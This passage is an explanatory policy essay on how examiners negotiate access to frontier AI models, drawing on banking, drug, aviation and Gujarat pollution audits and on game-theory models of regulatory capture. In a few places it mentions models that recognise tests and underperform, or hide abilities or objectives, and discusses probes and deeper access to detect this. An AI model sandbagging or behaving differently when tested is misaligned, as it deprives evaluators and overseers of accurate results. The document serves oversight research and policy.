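# How regulators get access to frontier AI systems, and what they give in exchange

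## What access means, who asks for it and what can be given in exchange

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They run their leading models on their own servers, where customers send text in and get text back. They keep the numbers that make up the model, the data it learned from and the records of how it behaved in internal tests inside the company. A government that wants to know whether a new model could help someone break into a power grid needs things that only the developer has, and the developer has reasons to withhold them. Access covers what the developer lets an outsider see or use, for how long and on what terms.

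Nobody has settled how much access is enough. Companies, evaluators and officials still share no working definition of access, according to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, an account of a meeting the British security think tank held in May 2026.

### Three kinds of examiner

A regulator, such as the European Commission's AI Office, is a public body that can legally demand information or access and impose penalties. A government tester is a public body that tests models but cannot compel access or punish a refusal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, which became CAISSI in 2026) are examples. An outside evaluator is a private organisation, usually a nonprofit, that examines a developer's models or safety practices. METR, for instance, measures how far AI systems can carry out substantial tasks on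 their own, and Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend.

| Examiner | Can it compel access? | Who pays it? | What governs publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Yes | Taxpayers, or fees set by law | The law, including its protection of trade secrets |
| Government tester | No | Taxpayers | Its agreement with the developer |
| Outside evaluator | No | Donors, or the companies it examines | Its contract with the developer |

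A developer risks a fine if it turns away a regulator but only some bad press if it turns away a tester or evaluator, so testers and evaluators have to keep the developer willing to cooperate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual result as one-off contracts that the public rarely sees the terms of and that give the developer a large say over the timing, scope and publication of the work.

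### What an examiner can see

The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing. With black-box access, an examiner sees only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds signals such as word probabilities, and white-box access includes the model's internal activations or its weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) added "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how a company built and deployed the system.

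Papers define these labels differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count a model's written reasoning as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to the server logs and system settings that a business customer would hold. What the access includes matters more than its label, and the types of access run roughly from shallow to deep as follows.

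The public interface is usually an API, a channel through which a program sends prompts and collects answers. Testing through it shows how the product treats ordinary customers, but it is a poor way to look for dangerous abilities, because safeguards hide what the model could do without them and query limits can leave a tester with too few answers for a reliable result. Pre-deployment testing, done before the public release, at least finds problems before they reach customers. Even API access worries developers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that outsiders have used APIs to extract training data and to "distil" models, which means training an imitation on the original's answers.

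A reduced-safeguard model is a version with some refusals or filters removed. Without one, a tester who gets a refusal cannot tell whether the model was unable to answer or was only trained not to. But a dishonest tester could use such a model to prepare a cyberattack, and leaked test notes would show other people where the filters fail.

A language model writes by giving every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be part of a word) a probability, and then picking one. Suppose a model would answer "yes" to some question one time in a thousand. A tester who can only collect answers needs about 3,000 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing that "yes" once, while a tester who can see the probabilities can read off 0.001 on the first try. This works best for short answers, because a long answer can be worded in countless ways. Charnock and colleagues warn that sharing these probabilities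 also reveals something about the developer's design, since an analyst can use them to work out the model's size and architecture.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but a customer may see only a summary. The raw text can show whether a model did badly because it lacked the ability or because it refused. It can also show signs that the model recognised a test and changed its behaviour. Participants at the RUSI meeting gave this behaviour as a reason why API testing alone is becoming less adequate. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported, lists raw reasoning among the outputs that could help a rival train a replica.

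Internal activations are the numbers a network computes as it turns a prompt into an answer. Researchers train small programs, called probes, to recognise patterns in them, such as the pattern that accompanies a false statement. Probes could reveal that a model is hiding an ability, but the evidence comes largely from models whose weights anyone can download. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Sharing activations also makes it easier for someone to reconstruct parts of the developer's model.

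The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. An examiner with the weights can retrain the model to bring out latent abilities and run any analysis. In one exercise that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with the weights and the training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team with only an API did not. The danger is that the weights will be stolen or carelessly leaked. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes a compromise called "de facto white-box" access, in which the examiner can run any process on the model but cannot copy the weights.

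The rest of the list concerns the company as much as the model.

- Training data helps an examiner guess which dangerous subjects a model has learned and check whether the developer's filters removed them. It may contain personal data, and the recipe for selecting it is a trade secret.
- Logs record what a system did, including the actions of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). An investigator needs them to reconstruct an incident. They can also contain users' private conversations.
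- Internal documents, from test reports to board minutes, show whether the company softened a bad result or ignored its own rules. They can reveal safeguard weaknesses, and they can embarrass the company in court.
- Staff interviews show how a procedure works in practice. An evaluator who talks to engineers at several companies may, without meaning to, carry know-how from one to another.

How far down this list an examiner should go depends on the question. Inputs and outputs may be enough to test for unlawful discrimination, according to *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency. One submission to the agency argued that auditors assessing the damage a thief could do with a stolen model need to simulate the thief's level of access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum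 for any audit and proposes deciding what further access is needed by framing the audit as a statistical hypothesis test. This is sensible because it forces the examiner to say in advance what evidence would change the verdict.

### What each side can offer

Examiners pay for staff skilled at drawing out a model's abilities and for the computing power to run thousands of tests, both of which can save the developer work. Governments can also provide people with security clearance and classified expertise, whom companies find hard to hire. These people know which steps towards a weapon are hard, so they can judge whether a model's answer would help someone build one.

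The examiner can also offer things that need no budget, such as a promise of confidentiality. Hurel and colleagues list terms such as background checks, the destruction of data afterwards, a ban on using the model's outputs for distillation, and a deadline in hours for telling the developer about any dangerous ability. The examiner can also give up part of its right to publish, often by granting a redaction right, which lets the developer have specified information removed from the report. Some redactions protect the public, such as removing instructions for bypassing a filter that criminals could use. But a reader cannot tell whether a missing paragraph held a trade secret or a bad result. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors read the full text and attest that the redactions were reasonable.

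Restraint in regulating is harder to observe. A government may delay a law while voluntary testing goes well, or a regulator may go easy on a firm that cooperates, and neither needs to write this down. If this goes far enough, it becomes regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the interests of the firms it oversees. Public credibility is a more open political benefit. A developer can cite independent tests to business customers, public buyers and perhaps a judge.

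The developer can also give the examiner free use of the model, help from its engineers, fees, and seconded staff (employees on loan). Free use and engineering help are hard to do without because an unreleased model has no set price and no manual. Still, each of these makes the examiner a little more dependent on the developer. Fees are the most worrying case. Brundage and colleagues recall that the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the auditor stood to lose a great deal by challenging its client. They recommend disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction.

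An examiner with little money can still offer secrecy and leniency in exchange for access, but most of the people harmed by those concessions have no part in the negotiations.

### Four routes in

Government testers work mainly by voluntary agreement. Either side can leave, so the arrangement has to stay worthwhile for both.

A developer cannot refuse a regulator that has the legal power to demand access, but the regulator still needs help. It can order a company to hand over its logs, for example, and still need an engineer to explain them. It also has to know what to ask for. Brundage and colleagues call the difficulty of confirming that the company has shown every relevant system, training run and decision the completeness problem. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* treats a regulator who arrives after an incident as the standard case of an investigator with only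 black-box access.

A government can also make access a condition of a benefit, most obviously a public contract. This works as long as the developer wants the benefit enough to accept inspection.

The last route is the company-paid audit. An audit is an examination of a system or company against a stated question or standard by someone other than the developer. Here the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor gets access easily because the developer hired it, but the developer can replace it the next year. Routes can combine, as when a law requires a company to buy an audit.

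### Ten staff and two weeks

*Audit Cards* (2025), a checklist for evaluation reports, includes access, time and the number of auditors among the details to report. Suppose a government tester has ten staff and two working weeks, or 100 staff-days, before a developer releases a model. The tester already has API access to a version of the model with reduced safeguards. The developer will either provide word probabilities and activations or allow two more weeks, but not both.

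Suppose setting up, adapting the tests and writing the report take 60 staff-days in any case, and one person can run and check ten long tasks a day. On the original terms, the remaining 40 staff-days give 400 results. If the model succeeds about half the time, that is enough to estimate its success rate to within about 5 percentage points, at 95 per cent confidence. Two more weeks raise the total to 1,400 results and reduce the margin to 2.6 points. Deeper access initially makes the estimate less precise. If learning to use the activations takes 30 of the original 40 staff-days, the remaining 10 give 100 results and a margin of about 10 points.

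A tester who wants to know how often the model can break into a mock computer network should therefore choose the extra two weeks. The added time also lets staff repair and repeat failed tests, which Charnock and colleagues say evaluators usually cannot do in three weeks or less. Their benchmark is a European code of practice that describes 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about one week.

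The opposite choice is better if the tester suspects that the model underperforms whenever it detects a test. The 1,400 results would then be a precise measurement of the wrong quantity, while even a hurried probe on the activations would have some chance of detecting the underperformance. Charnock and colleagues think deeper access can partly offset a short schedule, because word probabilities provide more information per query. But they also say the different aspects of access do not appear to be substitutable, since some hidden flaws are very hard to find from outside. Goyal and colleagues found that access, data and computing power can partly replace one another, depending on the task.

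The tester could also try to change the offer. Allowing more time would delay the developer's launch and require its staff to supervise the testers for longer, while deeper access would expose more of its system. If the tester's ten staff pass background checks and agree to work at the developer's office, on its machines, much of the objection to sharing activations goes away. Bringing an engineer who already knows the tools would also recover some of the 30 lost days.

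## How regulators in banking, medicines, aviation and pollution paid for access before 2023

Regulators in older industries also depend on the companies they oversee. A bank understands its own loans better than a visiting inspector does, and an aircraft maker employs more people who know its flight controls than any government does. Most regulators could compel access, but they still needed people to interpret what a company showed them, and money to pay those people. The United States tried three solutions, one each in banking, medicines and aviation. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists and a pollution regulator tested a fourth in a randomised trial.

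### Examiners inside the banks

By the time of the 2008 financial crisis, US supervisors had teams of examiners working inside the largest banks year-round. A resident examiner can read a bank's records as they come in and question its staff without arranging a visit. Anthropic has compared the outside evaluators it hosts to these resident examiners.

Banks cannot turn examiners away, and many also pay for the examinations. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks with a national charter, is funded by fees from those banks rather than by Congress. This saves taxpayers money, but it gives the supervisor a reason to keep its banks happy, because a US bank can switch to a state charter and stop paying those fees. JPMorgan Chase moved its lead bank to a state charter and later moved it back. Supervisors also give banks secrecy by not publishing their individual ratings,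 so outsiders have little to judge a supervisor by until a bank fails.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises several of the largest Wall Street banks, drew much of the criticism after 2008. In 2009 it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision, and he described staff who deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up. Five years later, journalists published recordings that Carmen Segarra, a former New York Fed examiner, had secretly made while stationed at Goldman Sachs. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften her findings. The New York Fed rejected her account and said it had dismissed her over her performance. Interviews and one examiner's tapes can show how closeness to banks might influence supervisors, but not how much leniency it produces.

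*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) measures the leniency of bank supervisors, though not of resident examiners in particular. Leniency is usually hard to measure because banks choose their supervisors. If a lenient supervisor has many weak banks, its leniency may have weakened them, or weak banks may have sought it out. The Riegle Act of 1994 removed this problem for many state-chartered banks. To cut paperwork, it had state and federal supervisors take turns examining them, every 12 or 18 months. The timetable did not depend on a bank's health, so neither supervisor should have consistently examined banks at worse times than the other.

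Each examination ends in a rating called CAMELS, after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed this by upgrading more often. The gap was widest for management, the component that depends most on the examiner's judgement. Banks also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits under federal examination. Some of these changes began before the federal examiners arrived, which suggests that banks prepared their books for a stricter examination.

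States whose supervisors were lenient by this measure had more bank failures, and more of their banks could not repay government aid after the crisis. This correlation across states is weaker evidence than the comparison within each bank, but it makes it harder to argue that the federal examiners were simply too strict.

The reasons for the leniency are less certain. Agarwal and colleagues found that state supervisors were easier on banks when local unemployment was high, and that a lack of money and skilled staff also mattered. They found no support for corruption, including the "revolving door" through which examiners leave for jobs at banks. However, the abstract of an earlier draft named capture by the industry as a partial explanation. One of the four researchers, David Lucca, also worked at the New York Fed, which is part of the Federal Reserve System, and some of the examiners the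 study found to be tough came from that system. This doesn't undermine the main comparison, but it is a reason to leave the question of motive open.

Rotating examiners does not always reduce leniency. State and federal supervisors had both examined these banks in every period, and when they began alternating, supervision became more lenient overall because the stricter examiner was absent half the time. The study also provides little evidence about the largest banks, since state-chartered banks made up about 80 per cent of US commercial banks by number but only 38 per cent by assets. It compared examiners with different employers and did not test whether resident examiners differ from visiting ones.

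### Drug companies pay for faster reviews

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) never had to bargain for data on new medicines, because a company cannot sell one until the agency has approved its application. But the FDA lacked the staff to read the applications. The agency itself blames chronic understaffing for delays that kept new AIDS drugs from American patients after patients abroad could get them. It had been reluctant to charge companies fees to fund more staff. In their history of the fees, Woodcock and Junod describe a 1983 study in which FDA planners repeated doubts about such fees that the agency had held for at least three decades.

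Congress authorised the FDA to charge drug companies fees in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. The law also required the FDA and the industry to agree on performance goals, as the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2017) explains. The main goals are deadlines for reviewing and acting on applications. The FDA can meet a deadline by refusing a drug, so the fees gave companies faster decisions but did not guarantee approval. The agency gave up some control of its timetable and gained the staff it needed to meet the deadlines.

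Congress meant the fees to supplement public money, but they now exceed it. The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* shows that fees paid for $1.36 billion of the $1.76 billion drug-review programme in fiscal 2025, or 77 per cent. The programme supported the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff. The FDA collected $329 million in fees in the scheme's first five years and $5.26 billion in the five years to 2022. By law, it must spend at least as much public money on reviews as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation, which came to $288 million in 2025. If it had spent only that minimum on a programme of the same size, fees would have covered 84 per cent.

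Drug companies help fund the FDA, but the design of the fees removes the most obvious incentive to approve a drug for money. A company pays when it submits an application, about $4.3 million for a full one in 2025, and the FDA keeps the fee even if it rejects the application. The fees go into a common pool, and four-fifths of the planned revenue comes from annual charges on drugs already approved, so no single decision matters much to the budget. A dissatisfied company also can't switch to another American agency, unlike a bank that can choose its regulator by choosing its charter.

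The industry has influence over the FDA because the agency's authority to charge fees expires every five years, and each time the FDA has to work out new commitments with the companies before Congress renews it. The present authority runs to the end of September 2027. BIO (2026), a trade association for biotechnology companies, points out that in past rounds the FDA has prepared layoff notices for thousands of reviewers as the date approached. BIO wants the renewal and has an interest in making a lapse sound frightening, but the prospect of losing three-quarters of a programme's money still weakens the FDA's negotiating position.

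Reviews did become faster. Supporters and critics of the fees agree on that but disagree about safety. Critics pointed to drugs recalled soon after approval, as Vogt and Randall reported in *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2002). Recalls alone prove little, since a country that approves a drug earlier will also be among the first to discover its side effects. The timing of approvals relative to deadlines is more informative. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed their data. If Carpenter was right, rushing to meet deadlines caused the problems, and a regulator could accept the fees and still avoid much of the harm by negotiating looser deadlines.

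AI testers have mostly had the deadlines without the money to hire more staff.

### Boeing's engineers act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, but it does not check every part of a design itself. Under a scheme called organization designation authorization, it delegates some of the checks to the manufacturer, so employees paid by Boeing check Boeing's designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA gets help from people who know the aircraft well and whom it would struggle to hire. In exchange, it gives up seeing much of the evidence first-hand.

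The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, blamed the crashes on bad technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

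The committee's staff documented several cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to pass on safety information, Business Jet Traveler reported. One such employee raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not tell the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately. The employee had nearly perfect access and understood what it revealed, but this did not help the FAA because the information was not passed on.

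Boeing also withheld evidence about how pilots would cope if the software misfired. US guidelines assume that a pilot will respond to a misfire within four seconds. The committee called Boeing's silence inexcusable but conceded that no rule had required the company to share the evidence. It used the case to argue for a duty to disclose.

An expert committee set up by the transportation secretary defended delegation, warning that radical changes could undermine the collaboration behind decades of improving safety, according to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. Flying had become very safe under this system, but a good average record does not rebut the finding that specific warnings went missing. The committee's point is a better argument for repairing delegation than for leaving it alone. Congress more or less agreed, and in December 2020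 it passed a law that kept the scheme and gave the FAA a say over which employees may act for it.

An AI developer's internal safety team is in a similar position to those Boeing employees, though it usually has no formal duty to a regulator. The team tests the model with the best access anyone has, and the government learns what the company decides to pass on.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

All three American arrangements developed for many reasons at once, so it is hard to say what would have happened under different terms. Gujarat offers better evidence. Since 1996 its more polluting factories had needed a yearly environmental audit, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years running, and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and factory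 owners all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. The price was another sign of this, because factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, then roughly $480, while doing the measurements properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to try something else. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. Half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things over 2009 and 2010:

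- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool of research money, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
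- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also re-checked some plants under the old system. The legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the limit, but the re-checks found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

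Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at factories they had been randomly assigned to than at factories that had hired them, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

The factories also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they argue that the readings were genuine.

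The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Better information led the dirtiest plants to cut their pollution but had little effect on most moderately dirty ones, which makes sense because their owners had less to fear from the board. The board ordered closures, cut off utilities or threatened to do so in more than 70 per cent of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, and in fewer than 10 per cent where the excess was under half the limit.

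Since every plant in the new system got the whole package, the trial cannot show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this part helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue persuasively that each part depends on the others. A better-paid auditor could keep inventing numbers if nobody checked. Re-checks would do little if factories could still hire auditors known to be lenient. And a randomly assigned auditor will still skip the measurements if the fee does not cover them.

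The board adopted much of the scheme in January 2015. 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds impact evaluations and had supported the trial, lists random assignment, a predetermined fee and re-checks among the changes. It does not list a central pool for paying auditors. If factories still pay auditors directly, they can delay payment. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that require random assignment for environmental audits but leave the fees to later guidelines. The rules also mention audits that a project's owner assigns, so it is unclear how much say owners still have in choosing auditors.

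### Which parts could work for AI

The payment arrangements should be the easiest to apply to AI. A government could charge every frontier developer a yearly levy, pool the money and pay evaluators from it at a rate that covers the work, as the FDA does with its reviewers and the Gujarat trial did with auditors. An evaluator would then lose nothing by reporting a bad result. The FDA's experience suggests giving the levy a permanent legal basis, so that developers cannot reopen the terms every five years.

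Random assignment is harder to apply to frontier AI. In the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms were available for a fairly standard job. Only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and some of them specialise in one kind of danger, so a draw might include only one or two candidates. The evaluators also need weeks to learn a developer's tools. Duflo and colleagues foresaw this problem for financial auditors, who have to learn a client's books, and suggested assigning them for longer than a year. A public body could still choose the evaluator when there are too few candidates for a lottery. The most important requirement is that the developer cannot replace an evaluator who embarrasses it.

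Re-checks might work even better for AI than for factories. A chimney's output changes from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest re-checker can get different readings. An AI developer can keep an exact copy of the model the first team tested, with its settings, and let a second team repeat a random share of the tests. The second team would need the same access as the first, so more people could leak something. Re-checks would still be a cheap way to catch careless or flattering work. Paying testers for accuracy would be possible where the result is a number, such as the share of hacking tasks a model completes. It would make less sense for judgements about whether a model is safe to release, because the second team's opinion is no more certain to be right than the first's.

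Re-checks do not help if the thing being measured behaves differently whenever someone measures it. Factories in Gujarat knew their audit dates in advance and could have switched on their filters just for the day. Unannounced visits prevent this, and they would also catch a developer that gave its evaluators a specially prepared model. But a model that recognises tests can recognise the second team's tests too, even if the company does not know they are coming, so catching it would take deeper access.

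The largest difference is that Gujarat's law set a numerical limit for each pollutant before any auditor arrived. Everyone measured pollutants in the same way, and the board could cut off the electricity of a plant that went far over a limit. Because compliance was precisely defined, the researchers could count false reports of it. Frontier AI has no agreed limit on, say, how much help a model may give someone planning a cyberattack. Developers have written their own thresholds, but they can revise them, and two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model has crossed one. Tests also go out of date as models improve, while the method for measuring soot stays the same for years.

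Auditors can avoid part of this difficulty by asking narrower questions, such as whether the developer ran the tests it says it ran on the model it released, whether it left out any results, and whether it followed its own written procedure before the launch. These questions have true or false answers that a second auditor could check, so the Gujarat arrangement would fit them fairly well. Someone would still have to penalize the developer when an audit finds a failure. In Gujarat, even truthful audits did little to change the plants that expected a mild response.

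## When an exchange for access lasts: the models

A developer deciding whether to let examiners in has to weigh the drawbacks and benefits of giving access and, like the factory owners in Gujarat, how severe the penalty for not complying is likely to be. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, can show when letting examiners in is the better choice for the developer.

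### Why a developer keeps cooperating

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A developer and a government deal once per period, say at each major model release. Each time the developer gives access, it loses c in staff time, delay and the risk of leaks. It also gets a benefit b, such as free expert testing and a result to show customers. If it refuses, it saves c and still gets this period's benefit, which its earlier cooperation earned. From the next period on, it loses the benefit and pays a legal penalty L every period. The developer values later periods less than the present one, so it multiplies the next period's gains and losses by d, a number between 0 and 1, the following period's by d², and so on.

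Refusing saves c in every period, which adds up to c/(1 − d). It loses b + L in every period except the current one, which adds up to d(b + L)/(1 − d). The developer keeps cooperating if the loss is at least as large as the saving. The 1 − d cancels, leaving

c ≤ d(b + L)

If c = 6, b = 5 and d = 0.9, the right-hand side without a penalty is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which is less than c, so the developer refuses. A penalty of 3 raises it to 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, which is more than c, so the developer cooperates. It still loses 1 in every period it gives access, but it would lose 3 in every period after a refusal.

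For a government tester, the penalty L is either zero or the harm that bad press would do to the developer. If L is zero, the tester would have to offer a benefit of at least 6.67 to get access that lowers the developer's payoff by 6. A voluntary agreement therefore has to leave the developer better off than having no agreement, which is hard for a tester with a small budget.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance each period that another government steps in and ends both the access and the penalty. The developer then has only a 0.8 chance of reaching the next period under the old terms, so its weight on that period falls from 0.9 to 0.72. The right-hand side falls to 0.72 × 8 = 5.76, and the developer refuses now, before the other government has done anything. It would refuse at any risk above about 17 per cent. Smaller countries do face this risk, as Britain did when a US request held models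 back from its testers. The first government could get the developer to cooperate again by raising its penalty to 3.4, but only if it has a law that allows this.

So far the examiner always notices a refusal. A developer could instead hand over a weakened model or incomplete logs and keep collecting the benefit until someone finds out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual condition that a firm complies if compliance costs less than the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from detection. In the illustration with a penalty of 3, complete evasion saves the developer 6 in every period, worth 60 in total. If it is discovered, it loses 8 in every later period. When the chance of discovery is one in three per period, the expected loss is also 60, so the developer gains by evading if the chance is lower than that.

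A one-in-three chance of catching a fault is harder to reach than it sounds. In a worked example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80 per cent of the time. Each audit then has a 32 per cent chance of catching any particular fault. Better tests, or a better choice of which controls to inspect, would raise that chance without more audits.

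### Why an examiner keeps quiet

The examiner also has future access to lose. Suppose access is worth 2 a period to it, its d is 0.8, and publishing an adverse finding would end the access. It would lose 1.6 next period, 1.28 in the one after, and so on, for a total of 2 × 0.8/0.2 = 8. It will therefore publish an adverse finding only if doing so is worth more than 8 to it, whether in public benefit or in credit for its work. It would withhold a finding worth 7, even though that finding could be serious.

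Better access makes this worse, because an examiner who can see more has more to lose by talking about what they see. If access is worth 4 a period, the threshold rises to 16.

The threshold falls if the developer is unlikely to carry out its threat. It is only 2 when the chance of losing access is one in four. A legal penalty that secures access also gives the examiner more freedom to publish. With L = 3, the developer in the earlier illustration would tolerate a burden of up to 7.2 a period and bears 6, so it could absorb another 1.2 in expected embarrassment before it would gain by ending the exchange.

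Long before frontier AI, economists studied regulators who had reasons to please an industry. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few firms each have a great deal at stake, while each voter has too little at stake to pay attention. In Stigler's account, firms want benefits such as subsidies and barriers against competitors, and they offer politicians votes and money in return. This is quite different from the situation of a testing institute that worries about losing access to a company's models.

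*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, comes closer because it treats capture as a problem of hidden information. A legislature relies on an agency to find out how efficient a firm is. The agency sometimes obtains proof, which it can hide but cannot forge. The firm earns more if the proof stays hidden, so it has reason to offer the agency something for its silence, such as a future job. The legislature can offer the agency a reward for reporting that is worth at least as much as the firm would offer for silence. It can also reduce what the firm gains from secrecy, though this means accepting a less efficient contract.

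In the publishing example, staying silent is worth 8 to the examiner. A government could offset that by protecting the examiner's budget and its staff's careers when access ends. It could also remove the temptation to stay silent by ordering the examiner to publish everything, but the developer will then add the expected embarrassment to c and may refuse access from the start if nothing compels it to give it.

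Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described a related dilemma in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Regulators and firms that deal with each other repeatedly learn to cooperate, but their familiarity also makes capture easier. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving a public-interest group all the information the regulator has, a seat in the negotiations and the same power to take the firm to court. The regulator could still forgive an honest mistake, but the group would see it do so and could object. Companies or officials might capture the group too, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to be able to compete for the role. For frontier AI, the main objection would be the risk of leaks, though a group that read the unredacted test report but had no access to the model would avoid much of that risk.

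### Giving regulators a reason to enforce

Several groups of researchers have built game-theory models of AI regulation specifically. Most use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing better and need not calculate perfectly. An outcome is stable if a few players who try something else end up returning to it.

These researchers all chose the payoffs themselves instead of fitting their games to data on real access agreements. In the simulation behind *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), for instance, an audit commissioned by the regulator cuts a developer's research efficiency by 15 per cent for three rounds. A developer's own accounts might show a very different effect. The games are useful for finding conflicting incentives, but much less useful for predicting how any particular agreement will turn out.

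*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, developers and regulators. In its main numerical examples, a user gains 4 from adopting a safe AI system, and gains less or loses from adopting an unsafe one. A developer earns 4 when a user adopts its system, spends 0.5 to make the system safe, and loses 1.5 if a regulator punishes it for an unsafe one. A regulator receives 4 in funding when a user adopts a system, and spends 0.5 on proper enforcement.

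In the basic version of the model, regulators always stop enforcing the rules. Their funding depends on how many users adopt AI, whether or not they enforce, so enforcement only adds an expense. Developers then stop paying for safety. Larger fines do not help because nobody imposes them. In the stable outcome, users adopt unsafe AI if it still benefits them, and otherwise adopt none.

Alalawi and colleagues then modelled rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers. If everyone uses AI and the reward exceeds the cost of punishing a developer by 1.5, enforcement is worthwhile for regulators only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. As developers become safer, regulators find fewer violations and enforce less, and then developers start cutting corners again. Some simulations repeated this cycle indefinitely. In others, users stopped trusting AI altogether.

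The better remedy was to let users see each regulator's reputation and adopt AI only under a regulator with a good one. A regulator that shirks then loses its 4 in funding, so spending 0.5 on enforcement is worthwhile even when there is nobody to catch. Trust, safe development and enforcement become stable together. The arrangement fails if enforcement costs 5, which is more than the funding it protects. *Trust or Check?* (2026), a game between users and developers, also supports conditional trust, because companies can shift more and more risk onto users who trust completely and stop checking.

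This result depends on users knowing which regulators are good, and on the regulator's income following users' choices. Neither condition fits a government tester, which is funded by taxes and may keep its reports private. Tying a regulator's budget to AI sales would make the game match reality more closely, but the regulator could also come to want sales for their own sake, a familiar worry about industry-funded regulators.

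### Paying auditors who find nothing

Private auditors pose the same problem more acutely. In 2019 Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government sets safety targets and developers must hire a licensed private regulator, in effect an auditor, to show that they meet those targets. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) asked in *Both eyes open* how the government should pay these regulators.

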